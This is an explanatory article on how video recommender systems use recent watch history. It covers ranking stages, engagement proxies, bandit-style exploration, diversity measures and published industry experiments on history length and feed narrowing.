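# Recent watch history, exploration and discovery in video recommendation

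## How a video feed is ranked, and what exploiting and exploring mean

A video recommender system is software that chooses which videos to show a viewer and in what order. Such systems fill YouTube's homepage, Facebook's Reels feed, and the feeds of TikTok and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with hundreds of millions of daily users. Much of their information about a viewer comes from what that viewer has watched. According to YouTube, its homepage relies primarily on watch history, while its choice of the next video relies mainly on the one now playing.

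In 2008, YouTube ranked videos by popularity and put the most popular ones on a single "Trending" page, which not many people watched, according to a 2021 YouTube blog post. With personal ranking, a cooking enthusiast no longer had to scroll past the day's most popular sports clips. But a system that learns from what someone has just watched may keep recommending more of it, and the viewer may never come across other things they would have liked. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether it leaves viewers worse off, partly because they study it in very different ways and partly because they use words like "diversity" to mean different things.

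### One request, from opening the app to the first video

When a viewer opens the app, the system has to fill the screen almost at once from a catalogue that, at YouTube, contains billions of videos. No platform can run its best model on every video. Zou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, trace the standard industrial design to this constraint. The system works in stages, using fast, rough methods first and slow, precise ones at the end, when few videos remain.

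The first stage is candidate generation, also called retrieval or recall. *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description that Meta updated in June 2026, lists where the candidates come from: accounts the viewer follows, reels similar to those the viewer recently interacted with, and accounts similar to the ones that posted them. A lightweight model then keeps roughly 10 to 100 reels. For the Video tab of the same app, Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* puts the number at about 1,000. On the short-video platform in *GoalRank* (2025), which has over half a billion daily users, retrieval cuts tens of millions of videos to 120, and the viewer sees six of them.

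Recent history therefore affects which videos are considered before any careful ranking begins. A video unlike anything the viewer has interacted with may never become a candidate, and later stages cannot add it. A video can also become a candidate by being popular. The simulated platform in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026), which copies the usual industrial layout, draws about a hundred candidates from followed creators, the fastest-rising 1% of videos, and a search for videos close to the viewer's known interests.

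Next, a larger model predicts several things the viewer might do with each candidate. *TransAct* (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model at the image-saving site Pinterest that gives a separate probability for each action, such as clicking on an item, saving it or hiding it. The inputs differ from page to page. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026), which reports on a production video service, tests features for the watch page that describe the candidate, the video now playing and the viewer's watch history. On the homepage nothing is playing, so these features describe only the candidate and the watch history.

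Meta's description of Reels lists ten significant predictions, from how long the viewer will watch a reel to how likely they are to hide it. The inputs to all ten include the reels that the viewer has recently liked, watched, shared or commented on. Meta does not publish how much each input counts, so the list does not show how strongly recent behaviour affects each prediction.

The system then has to turn several predictions into one order. The usual method is a weighted sum:

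S = Σ w_h × f_h

Here h stands for an action, f_h is the predicted probability that the viewer takes it, and w_h is the weight that the platform gives it. Unwelcome actions, such as hiding a video, get negative weights. In an invented example, the weights are 1 for finishing the video, 5 for a like and −20 for a hide. A video from a channel the viewer watches every day has probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.01 for these actions, so it scores 0.60 + 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.65. A video on an unfamiliar subject has probabilities of 0.40, 0.08 and 0.005, so it scores 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.70 and ranks higher. If the platform cuts the weight of a like from 5 to 2, the same two videos score 0.50 and 0.46 for the same viewer, and the one from the familiar channel ranks first.

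So part of what looks like a prediction about the viewer is a decision by the platform. The social network X uses the same design for its feed. When it released its ranking code in January 2026 (covered in PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*), the accompanying notes described the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities. Engineers have mostly set such formulas by hand. At Kuaishou, He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*, replaced the formula with a model that compares candidate videos with one another, and time spent in the app rose by 1.39%. They still had to decide what the model should count as a better video, and they chose to rank videos with several positive reactions above those with one, and those with one above those with none.

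The last stage arranges the page. It may remove a second video by the same creator, insert advertisements, or adjust the order to meet business requirements, as Pinterest's "blending" layer does. In the short-video app described in *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025), the final reordering happens on the viewer's device. Variety is easiest to impose by rule at this last stage, although the rule can only rearrange videos that the earlier stages selected.

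### Why engagement is a proxy

Ranking models learn mostly from implicit feedback, which is behaviour the platform records without asking users anything, such as clicks, seconds watched and videos skipped. Explicit feedback, such as a star rating or a survey answer, is closer to an opinion but much scarcer. "Engagement" is the general word for the recorded behaviour, and it usually also includes likes and saves. Platforms optimise for engagement because they have so much data on it and because time spent is worth money to them. Zou and Sun describe the main goal of content platforms as getting people to stay longer, which allows more advertising and paid memberships.

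Engagement partly reflects whether viewers are satisfied, but YouTube has found problems with one measure of it after another. Clicks were an early measure. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several videos with promising titles and find that each showed a person in a bedroom talking about the match, yet the system counted every click as a success. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was also an imperfect measure. YouTube's blog post gives a first-person example of sometimes staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube then began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Because few people respond, a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given, and YouTube holds back some real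 ratings to check the predictions.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) compares the interests a system infers with those viewers report. The company asked viewers, in the middle of their feeds, how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Its earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers agreed with slightly less than half of the matches found by these rules. A model that learned from the survey answers reached 63.2%. In an A/B test (a live experiment that randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a system) with over 10 million users, the new model raised high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%, which suggests that satisfaction and engagement can rise together. But viewers are unlikely to say that a subject they have never encountered matches their interests, so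 a system that learns from this survey may get better at serving known tastes without getting better at finding new ones.

Other survey questions are about what viewers expect to do later. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, compared three questions: whether the video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth the viewer's time, and how likely the viewer was to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers across 18 countries. Answers about returning were a better predictor of whether people came back the next day than answers to either of the other questions, and better than engagement signals. This is evidence against treating a click as a request for more of the same. But returning is also a behaviour that platforms profit from, and people can return out of habit to something they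 don't much value.

A signal's meaning also varies with the user and the kind of video. He et al. found that new Kuaishou users followed creators at more than twice the rate of the most active users (0.33 against 0.14 on their normalised scale). People tended to show that they liked film and television clips by watching longer, and that they liked music by pressing buttons. A system that weights these signals the same way for every user and every kind of video will therefore misjudge what some people like.

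A more basic limitation is that a platform gets reactions only to what it showed. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a correction for this kind of selection bias that was built into the ranking system of a large video-sharing platform. If the system never shows a viewer astronomy videos, it collects no evidence that the viewer likes them, so it has no basis for showing any on the next request. This cycle is called the feedback loop, and exploration is the standard remedy.

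### Exploiting and exploring

A recommendation system exploits when it shows a video it already predicts the viewer will engage with. It explores when it shows a video whose appeal is uncertain, to learn about it or to offer the viewer something new. Both terms come from the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds and can learn the odds only by playing.

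*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that can be adapted to video. In the video version, the three options are subjects, and a success is a video that the viewer finishes. The system has shown cookery 1,000 times with 600 successes, news 1,000 times with 400, and astronomy only five times with two. It therefore estimates the chance that the viewer finishes a video at about 0.6 for cookery and about 0.4 for both news and astronomy, but the astronomy estimate is little more than a guess.

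The greedy rule picks the option with the highest estimate, which here is cookery. One more result barely changes an estimate based on a thousand, so the rule will probably keep picking cookery forever. It can also settle on the wrong option. If the worst of three good options happens to succeed on its first two trials, its estimate stays above 0.5, the starting guess for the other two, and the system never tries them.

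Epsilon-greedy makes the greedy choice most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks at random from all the options. It eventually tries astronomy this way, but it tries news at random just as often, even though a thousand results have almost ruled news out.

Upper confidence bound rules score each option by the top of the plausible range for its success rate, so a lack of evidence raises an option's score. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) covers one version, Bayes-UCB, which uses a high percentile of the current belief about each option's success rate. At the 95th percentile, cookery scores about 0.63, news 0.43 and astronomy 0.73, so the system tries astronomy.

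Thompson sampling draws one random value from the current belief about each option and picks the option with the highest draw. In the example, it picks cookery 82% of the time, astronomy 18% and news practically never. Each percentage is also the probability, given the results so far, that the option is the best, so the method mostly tries options whose results might change the decision.

Ranking a feed is harder than choosing among three slot machines because there are millions of options, tastes shift, and the viewer sees several videos at once. Sorting candidates by the score S and showing the top of the list is the greedy rule, even if a sophisticated model produces the score. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a compromise at Google, in which the system fills some of the places with the items its model rates most probable and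 draws the rest at random, with better-rated items more likely to be drawn.

The purpose of exploration matters as much as the rule. The textbook purpose is to reduce the model's uncertainty. The platform accepts some weaker recommendations now in exchange for better training data, and viewers benefit later, if at all. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from user exploration, their term for the search for interests a viewer has not yet shown. They argue that user exploration can help the viewer much sooner, because people tire of one kind of content as they consume more of it, an effect called satiation.

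Platforms also explore to learn about new videos, which is called item exploration. A new upload has no record, so some viewers have to see it before the system can judge it. The simulated platform mentioned above shows each new video about 200 to 500 times and lets it into the general pool only if more than 15% of those showings produce engagement. *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, a 2023 study of a large commercial platform, links item exploration to growth in the number of videos that viewers can discover, and links that growth to gains in their long-term satisfaction.

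These purposes need not go together. *Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a search for fresh and little-seen items within interests the system already knows about. A chess fan who gets a new video from an unknown chess channel is helping the platform explore, but is still watching chess. Exploitation can also produce unfamiliar recommendations. YouTube's blog post gives the example of a viewer who likes tennis videos and gets a jazz video because other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz. Jazz is new to this viewer, but if the system has seen the pattern in enough other people, it may be quite sure of its prediction, which would make the recommendation exploitation by the definition above. A platform could therefore widen what people see just by predicting better, or explore a great deal without widening any viewer's range of subjects.

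### Different things that "diversity" can mean

Exposure diversity is the variety of items the system shows to one viewer. Pinterest, for instance, counts how many broad interests, such as art, beauty or sport, appear among the items each user views in the feed. Consumption diversity is the variety of items the viewer watches. Exposure diversity can rise while consumption diversity stays flat if the viewer skips every added item. Aggregate diversity is how evenly the whole audience's watching is spread across the catalogue.

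Each viewer can watch a more varied set of videos without the videos watched by all viewers together becoming more varied. For example, suppose three viewers each watch six videos a day, both before and after a change to the feed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 chess | 3 football, 3 pop music |
| Ben | 6 cookery | 3 football, 3 pop music |
| Carla | 6 cycling | 3 football, 3 pop music |
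| Subjects per viewer | 1 | 2 |
| Subjects anyone watches | 3, with 6 views each | 2, with 9 views each |

Every viewer now watches twice as many subjects, but aggregate diversity has fallen, because all three have moved to the same popular material and nobody watches chess, cookery or cycling any more. A platform could report this change as a success for diversity, even though a chess channel could call it a disaster.

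Novelty is how little known an item is among all users, so a video with forty views is novel and a worldwide hit is not. Some writers use the word for whatever a particular person hasn't met before. Yan's *Is accuracy the only metric that matters in recommendation systems?* measures novelty across all users and calls the personal kind unexpectedness. By this definition, football is not novel even though it was new to Ana, because most users already know it.

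A serendipitous recommendation is one that the viewer likes and that lies outside the subjects they have watched within some set period. Chen and colleagues count an item as serendipitous if the user responds to it positively and its topic cluster, a machine-made grouping of similar items, differs from those of everything the user has interacted with so far. The count depends on how finely the clusters divide the catalogue and how far back the history goes. It also treats a click or a few minutes of watching as a sign of enjoyment, so it has the same problems as other proxies. The interview study *What Is Serendipity?* (2025) examines what users themselves experience as serendipitous, and treats the broadening of a person's taste as one variety that researchers have neglected. Its definition is closer to what most people mean by the word but much harder to compute for a billion users.

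### What "over-exploiting" would mean

A feed over-exploits when it relies on recent behaviour more than would serve the viewer best over a longer period, such as weeks or months. If r is how heavily the feed relies on recent behaviour, and V(r) is how well it serves the viewer over three months, then the feed over-exploits when a lower r would give a higher V. The claim that a feed over-exploits compares the existing feed with one that someone could have built instead, and it can be false.

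A recommender can show a narrow feed without over-exploiting. Someone who is tiling a bathroom this week may want only tiling videos, and someone else may have loved one kind of music for thirty years. A broader feed would give these viewers worse recommendations. Xia and colleagues note that more diversity isn't always desirable, because it can reduce relevance. A recommender can also over-exploit while showing a broad feed. If a viewer watched six subjects last week, the system can keep recommending those six in the same proportions for months without ever testing a seventh that the viewer would have liked better than any of them.

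The result of comparing two feeds also depends on how long the test runs. Exploration tends to make a feed worse at first, because many of the unfamiliar videos don't interest the viewer, and the benefit of whatever it finds comes later. A test that stops after a few days will therefore tend to favour the feed that relies more on recent behaviour. But a short test could instead favour the feed that explores more, if people click on unfamiliar videos out of curiosity and then lose interest.

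People are most likely to misunderstand each other over the choice of V. YouTube gives its system the goals of helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction. A system that fully achieved the second goal would not over-exploit, almost by definition, but having the goal is not evidence of achieving it. If V is time spent, a feed can do well on this test even if its viewers wish they had watched less. If V is based on survey answers, it depends heavily on the question and on who responds. V is also usually an average over millions of people. The same change to a feed may help viewers who are growing bored and annoy those who were content, so the average will show little or no change even though the feed over-exploits for some viewers.

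## Engineering tests: what recent history does to a ranking model

Engineers at several platforms have run part of the comparison needed to judge whether a ranking model over-exploits. They change how much of a person's history the model receives, or how the model uses it, and measure the effect on engagement and, less often, on variety. The most detailed results come from Pinterest, which is not mainly a video service but uses models similar to those on video platforms. At Pinterest, recent actions were the model's most useful input, partly because of how people behave and partly because of what engineers train these models to predict.

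### Training a model to predict the next watch

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube rebuilt its recommender with neural networks, using one to choose candidates and another to rank them. The system is a decade old, but the paper explains the reasons for its design in unusual detail.

The candidate model treats recommendation as a guessing task: given what this viewer has done, which of about a million videos will they watch next? A list of numbers, u, represents the viewer, and a list of the same length, v_i, represents each video i. The predicted probability that the viewer watches video i next is

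P(i) = exp(v_i · u) / Σ_j exp(v_j · u)

The product v_i · u is large when the two lists point in the same direction. To calculate u, the network averages the lists for recently watched videos and combines this average with recent searches, location, age and other facts. Covington and colleagues used up to 50 recent videos in their experiments. If 40 of the 50 were about chess, the average lies close to other chess videos, which then tend to get high probabilities. An interest that last showed up 60 videos ago does not affect the average.

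Many recommenders learn by hiding a random item from someone's history and predicting it from everything else, including what came later. YouTube's engineers got better results in live tests when they used only earlier behaviour to predict the next watch. People usually watch a series in order, and they often start on a genre with its most popular artists before moving on to smaller ones, so what they watch next depends on what they have already seen. But training a model to predict the next watch rewards it for matching what the viewer does next, and not for recommending a video that would have started a new interest.

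A model with this target can also predict accurately but recommend poorly. Suppose someone has just searched for "taylor swift". The next video they watch will very likely come from the search results, so a model given that search can predict accurately by filling the homepage with the same results. Covington and colleagues found that repeating the last search page on the homepage performed very poorly. They gave the model the search words as an unordered collection to hide which search came last. They also trained it on all YouTube viewing, including videos embedded in other websites, rather than only on viewing that followed a recommendation. Otherwise, they wrote, the recommender would be "overly biased towards exploitation" and new videos would have trouble surfacing.

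The ranking model predicts watch time using a form of logistic regression that weights each click by the minutes watched, as quoted in The Morning Paper's research summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). Suppose YouTube shows a video 100 times, and four people click and watch for ten minutes each. The model learns odds of 40 to 96, or about 0.42, which is close to the true average of 0.40 minutes per showing. If ten people instead click on a misleading title and leave after 30 seconds, the odds are 5 to 90, or about 0.06. This method penalises clickbait, but it counts only the minutes from that one viewing, so the target is nearly as immediate as a click.

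Before a live test, engineers usually compare models on logged data, and these offline scores favour recent behaviour too. A common academic test hides the last item each person interacted with and checks how high the model ranks it. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Long-Short View Gap in Sequential Recommendation without Cached History*, trained two models on histories of 200 actions from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, then shortened the histories at prediction time. Their score would be 1 if the hidden item always ranked first. Both models scored about 0.52 with all 200 actions, and about 0.48 and 0.44 with only the last five.

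The test somewhat favored short histories. The model ranked each hidden item against 1,000 others drawn at random from about two million. Most of the 1,000 were presumably unrelated to what the person was shopping for, so resemblance to the last few actions was often enough to pick out the hidden item. The test also counted each of the other items as a wrong answer, even if the person would have loved it.

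Covington and colleagues at YouTube warned that live results do not always agree with offline ones. They also noted that the choice of what to predict strongly affects results in live tests but is very hard to evaluate offline.

### Why many models get only a short history

A longer history takes more time to fetch and process, and YouTube's 2016 system had only tens of milliseconds to score millions of videos. On a short-video app, the last 50 or 100 actions may cover less than a day. *TWIN* (2023), which describes a ranking system at Kuaishou, reports that the average user watched about 134 videos a day and 14,500 in six months.

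Pinterest's 2023 model, TransAct, added a component that reads a user's recent actions. On ordinary processors, this raised the time needed to score a batch of 256 items from 22 milliseconds to 712. Xia and colleagues moved the work to graphics processors and rewrote much of the software, which cut the time to 8 milliseconds at about the original cost. They still limited the history to 100 actions because of cost and delay, although results in their offline tests kept improving with longer histories. When a feed seems to stop reflecting someone's older interests, the reason may be that a longer history was too expensive to process.

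Engineers can also train a model on long histories and then serve it with short ones. When Shi and colleagues did this with the last 20 actions, using two models and three sets of shopping and film data, the accuracy score fell by 0.017 to 0.079. Some of that loss occurred because the models had learned to put leftover attention on the first few items in a history, whatever those items were, and removing them disrupted the calculation. This part of the loss had little to do with missing information about users' tastes. Replacing five of the 20 recent actions with five of the oldest recovered part of the loss.

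Shi and colleagues changed how the models score items and distribute their attention, then briefly retrained a small part of each one on short histories. With only 20 actions, the adapted models beat the original versions that had the full history. A platform that cares only about predicting the next action could lose little by keeping a short window. The study measured accuracy but not variety, so it doesn't show whether a feed built this way would be broader than other feeds based on short histories.

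### What TransAct did to Pinterest's feed

For each of a user's last 100 actions, TransAct receives the time, the type of action (saving, clicking or hiding, for example) and a 32-number summary of the item. It attaches the candidate item's summary to each action. A transformer, a kind of neural network that weighs the parts of a sequence against one another, then determines which past actions matter for this candidate. The ranking model combines the result with other information, including a long-term profile that Pinterest recalculates once a day.

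Xia and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time and counted how many of the three top-ranked items people had saved. This number fell by 8.59% without TransAct, by 2.46% without the long-term profile, and by 0.67% without all the other information about the user. Recent actions thus mattered over three times as much as the long-term profile on this measure. But the measure counts only immediate saves, where recent actions should help most. It also relies on feeds assembled by earlier versions of the system. The engineers shuffled the order of items in a small share of sessions to keep position on the page from distorting the results, but this does not correct for selection bias.

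The live test compared TransAct with a ranking model that did not receive the sequence of recent actions. Each version served 1.5% of home feed visitors. With TransAct, people saved 11% more items, hid 10% fewer and spent 2% more time on Pinterest. Among people who had not saved anything in the previous four weeks, saves rose by 17%, probably because the system had little other information about them. Since people saved more recommendations and hid fewer, it is hard to call this over-exploiting without further evidence.

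Exposure diversity, however, fell by 2 to 3%. The real narrowing could be larger, because Pinterest counts only broad interests, the top level of a hierarchy of about 28,000. If someone's feed shrinks from watercolour, sculpture and printmaking to watercolour alone, it still covers one broad interest, art, and the count does not change. The fall is also a little more striking because people spent more time on the site, which would normally expose them to more interests.

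Without retraining, TransAct's advantage in saves shrank over two weeks, so Pinterest now retrains the model twice a week. Xia and colleagues' explanation is that a model that depends on recent behaviour goes out of date quickly. Fresh data restored much of the gain, which fits their explanation better than the possibility that users had grown bored with a narrower feed. They also saw a larger improvement after launching TransAct for everyone than in the test. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which a more responsive feed draws more clicks and saves for the model to learn from. If the narrowing grows in the same way, a test on 1.5% of users would underestimate it, though the evidence for this compounding is about engagement, not narrowing.

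### Hiding the last few hours during training

Xia and colleagues thought the loss of variety could hurt retention in the long run, and they looked for a way to reduce it. Their solution was to hide some of the most recent actions while the model was learning. For each pass through the training data, the software picks a random length of time T between 0 and 24 hours and removes every action from the last T hours before the request. An action that happened a hours ago is hidden whenever T is greater than a, so for actions less than a day old

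P(hidden) = 1 − a/24

The mask therefore hides an action from an hour ago in about 96% of passes, one from 12 hours ago in half of them, and one from two days ago in none. The model has to learn to predict well from older behaviour because the newest is usually missing. When the model ranks a real feed, the engineers switch the mask off and the model receives all 100 actions.

With the mask, diversity fell by only about 1%, and saves did not drop. Between half and two-thirds of the original narrowing had therefore done nothing to increase saves, Pinterest's main measure of relevance. This is some of the clearest engineering evidence that a model can rely on recent behaviour more than necessary. It does not prove that the feed over-exploited, because nobody measured whether the extra variety left users better off after several months.

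The effect of hiding information depends on what is hidden. The team also tried removing a fixed share of actions at random, regardless of age, and raising the dropout rate, a standard training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Both raised diversity, but engagement fell. The time mask may have avoided this drop in engagement because it left older actions alone and removed the ones the model relied on too readily. Unlike lowering the scores of familiar items after the model has made its predictions, the mask changes what the model learns.

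### Longer memories

Two years later, Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TransAct V2*, described a version of Pinterest's model that can use a much longer history, about 10,000 actions going back as far as two years. They expected this to broaden the feed, because they thought using only recent actions led to a narrow focus.

The transformer still cannot process 10,000 actions for every candidate in time, so V2 first searches the long history for actions on the items most similar to each candidate. It does the same with two shorter lists, one of recent actions and one of items the user has seen. It then adds the latest actions, whether or not they resemble the candidate, and passes 192 actions in all to the transformer. If someone saved dozens of garden designs last year but has spent the past week saving wedding dresses, V2 can find the old saves when a garden design comes up as a candidate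 and rank it highly. The first TransAct would have compared the design with wedding dresses, and only the long-term profile could have raised its ranking.

V2 also trains the transformer on a new task. Besides predicting how a user will react to a candidate, it has to predict the user's next action, using items the user saw and ignored as examples of what not to predict. Because V2 introduced the long history and the new task together, the overall result doesn't separate their effects, but Pinterest also tested the new task on its own. Both columns below show changes relative to the first TransAct.

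| | New training task alone | Full TransAct V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Saves | +0.27% (not significant) | +6.35% |
| Hides | −6.26% | −12.80% |
| Exposure diversity | +0.08% (not significant) | +0.45% |
| Time spent | +0.10% (not significant) | +1.41% |

The new task accounts for about half of the fall in hides and little of the other changes. Most of the rise in saves, and probably in diversity, therefore seems to come from the longer history. However, no group received the long history without the new task, and the two may work better together. Training the model harder on the next action did not make the feed measurably narrower, so the immediate target may do less harm than the short window, at least when a model already uses recent actions heavily.

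Relevance rose and variety fell in the 2023 test, but both rose in 2025, so increasing relevance does not always reduce variety. The earlier model may have filled the feed with a viewer's interest that week partly because its short watch history gave it too little evidence of their other interests. If so, a platform could widen its feeds somewhat without showing people things they care less about.

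The 0.45% gain in diversity is small, though, and some or all of it could come from people spending 1.41% more time in the app. If they scrolled past more items as a result, they would have come across slightly more interests even with the same mix of items. Searching a long history also isn't the same as user exploration. The search can bring back the garden designs, but it has no old astronomy actions to find for someone who has never saved or clicked on anything about astronomy.

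The closest test on a video platform was run on Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make It Long, Keep It Fast*, describe a model that compares each candidate video directly with up to 10,000 of the user's past actions. In a month-long live test, users finished 3.3% more videos and spent 0.9% more time in the app. The average number of content categories per user rose by 1.6%, which the engineers call "slightly higher diversity".

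That gain is bigger than Pinterest's, and the service consists mostly of short videos. But the previous system could already search a history of 10,000 actions and pass on the relevant ones. The test therefore compares two ways of using a long history, and provides little evidence about the effect of lengthening a short one. The categories are machine-generated clusters, so the figure is not comparable with a count of Pinterest's broad interests. The extra viewing time may also explain part of the figure.

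Douyin's experiments also show how much recent behaviour matters within a long history. To save computing power, Guan and colleagues trained the model on an average of about 2,000 actions per person and gave it up to 10,000 in use. Its predictions of which videos people would finish improved when they kept the most recent actions for training, but not when they picked actions at random from the whole history. Pinterest's success in hiding recent actions is compatible with this because its mask never hid more than a day, whereas 2,000 videos would be about two weeks' worth at the rate of viewing on Kuaishou. Both results fit a model that needs data from the last few weeks but can learn well without always having the last few hours.

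Computing limits have since loosened further. In *SequenceO1*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that now serves all of Douyin's traffic and uses histories of up to 100,000 actions, roughly a year of viewing. It compresses the history into a summary of fixed size, typically 500 to 1,000 entries, and can reuse the summary for up to an hour. With this reuse, the long-history part of the model needs about one sixty-fourth of the computation that a direct comparison with all 100,000 actions would take. A separate part of the model still examines the last 10,000 actions in full for every request.

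Over a month on Douyin, this model raised viewing time by 1.5% and completed videos by 2.3%, and reduced dislikes by 7%. It was again compared with a system that already had access to a long history. The live test measured activity, viewing time and reactions, none of which shows whether people saw a wider range of subjects. The fall in dislikes suggests better recommendations, but the feed could have improved either by bringing back forgotten interests or by serving current ones more precisely. The result does show that the largest platforms no longer have to rely on a few dozen or a few hundred recent actions for the sake of speed.

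Better use of history does not automatically help new or little-known videos either. *MARS* (2025) reports a two-week test of a new way to search users' histories on Kuaishou. Viewing time rose slightly, but exposure changed by 0.011% for little-watched videos and −0.019% for newly uploaded ones, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more drastic redesign at Kuaishou, a model with a context length of 3,000. In a one-week test on 5% of traffic, the model increased likes, follows and comments, but views of new videos with little or no record fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in its Lite version. An engineer who looked only at the engagement figures would have missed this drop. Kuaishou had changed much more than the length of the history, so the result does not mean that longer histories hurt new uploads.

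## Mathematical models and simulations of the feedback loop

In a model or simulation, researchers can follow the feedback loop for much longer than most live tests last, and they can compare the feed with what the viewer truly likes, which no platform can observe. But they have to assume how viewers behave, and they reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions.

### How a greedy system gets stuck

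Suppose a system chooses between two topics for one viewer, who would finish 50% of the videos about topic A and 60% of those about topic B. The system does not know these rates. So far the viewer has finished six of ten videos about A and neither of two about B. If the system starts from a uniform prior, meaning that it considers every completion rate equally likely before it has any data, its estimate for a topic is

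(completions + 1) / (plays + 2)

This gives 0.58 for A and 0.25 for B, so a greedy system plays A. As results come in, the estimate for A settles near the true rate of 0.5, still far above 0.25, so the system keeps playing A. The chance that A's estimate ever falls below B's is less than one in 10,000. The viewer finishes about 100 fewer videos per 1,000 slots than if the system had always played B, and the loss doesn't show up in the data. Such a start isn't rare, since someone who finishes 60% of B videos will fail to finish the first two 16% of the time.

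Now suppose the system reserves 5% of slots for whichever topic has the lower estimate. It then takes roughly 200 slots to show ten B videos. With average luck, the viewer finishes six of them, which raises B's estimate to 7/14, or 0.5, about level with A. Over the first 1,000 slots, exploring gains about 77 completions. If B's true rate were 0.3 instead, exploring would lose about ten completions over the same period, because 50 slots would go to a topic with a completion rate 0.2 lower than A's. If these are the only two possibilities, exploring increases expected completions once the chance that B is better exceeds about 12%. Instead of a fixed 5%, Thompson sampling would start by giving B about 10% of slots and reduce this share if the viewer kept leaving B videos unfinished.

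In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025), Slivkins, Xu and Zuo showed that a greedy system can get stuck like this if there is a "decoy", an inferior option that performs exactly as it would if it were the best one. Topic A is a decoy because a viewer who finishes half of A videos might finish 60% of B videos or only 25%, and showing only A videos never reveals which. If the system knew that the two rates added up to 110%, showing A videos would reveal B's rate and the problem would disappear. The three researchers proved that greedy choice has some chance, possibly a very small one, of staying on the wrong option forever when there is a decoy, and that it eventually succeeds when there isn't, as does almost any other sensible rule.

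Real platforms are somewhere in between, because they can learn about B from other viewers. Greedy choice can succeed if users are varied enough and a simple formula links their characteristics to what they like. If the only link is that similar users like similar things, greedy choice fails in almost all cases.

The number of options also affects how well a greedy method works. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) gives conditions under which the method's total loss grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of choices the system makes, provided that the number of options available is larger than that square root. For 10,000 recommendations, this means more than 100 options. The system still wrongly discards good topics, but with so many available it finds others that are nearly as good. A viewer could be well served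 on this measure and still never see most of the topics they would have liked.

### What one binge does to the estimate

Many feeds also give recent behaviour extra weight. Suppose the system now has a long record of both topics, including 100 plays of A, and correctly estimates completion rates of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. One evening the viewer searches for A and finishes six videos in a row. If every play counts equally, A's estimate rises only to 0.53 and B stays ahead. If each play instead counts 10% less than the next play of the same topic, A's estimate after k completions in a row is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9^k. It overtakes B's at the third video and reaches 0.73 at the sixth. If the viewer then goes back to finishing about half of A's videos, the greedy system plays A about nine more times before B leads again.

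The viewer loses only about one completion as a result, and the extra weight helps the system adapt faster when tastes change. If the viewer had developed a lasting taste for A and now finished 90% of its videos, the recency-weighted system would put A first after about three plays, while the system that weights all plays equally would need 34.

A run of unlucky skips can do more harm than a binge. Two skipped B videos in a row drop B's estimate from 0.60 to 0.49, below A's, and a longer run drops it further. The system then stops playing B, so B's estimate stays low until A has a bad run. But if old plays lose weight as days pass, even when the topic doesn't appear, B's estimate drifts back towards the starting guess of 0.5 and the system tries B again. Forgetting then acts as a crude form of exploration. Recency weighting tends to make a feed switch abruptly between topics rather than get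 stuck on one.

### If recommendations change what people like

The viewer in these examples has fixed tastes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied what happens if each recommendation also changes the viewer's interest. In their model, μ_t is the viewer's interest in an item at step t, which is positive if the viewer likes the item and negative if the viewer dislikes it. An item can be one video or a whole category. They call the loop degenerate if interest moves arbitrarily far from where it started, in either direction.

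The simplest version leaves out chance. Each time the system shows the item, interest changes according to

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b

where k is how strongly existing interest feeds on itself and b is a constant push. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after 50. With k = −0.1, it shrinks to 0.35 after ten and fades towards zero. More generally, interest settles at a stable level whenever k is between −2 and 0, and normally grows without limit when k is above 0. Whether a taste runs away therefore depends on a fact about people, the value of k, which the paper assumes and does not measure.

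Jiang and colleagues also proved a version with random responses. If interest rises on average once it is high enough, falls on average once it is low enough, and changes by a limited amount at each step, then repeated exposure will certainly drive it towards plus or minus infinity. They also defined a weaker kind of degeneracy, in which interest passes every limit at some point but may come back. This definition is weak enough that even a taste that is always pulled back to its starting level can meet it, given infinite time.

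Jiang and colleagues simulated one viewer with a catalogue of 100 items, showing five at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking a shown item changed the viewer's interest in it by δ, and not clicking changed it by −δ. They drew δ for each item at random between −0.01 and 0.01. They write that interest in every item goes to infinity under these rules, but by their theorem this follows only for items with a positive δ, about half of them. When δ is negative, clicking makes the viewer like an item less, and interest tends back towards zero.

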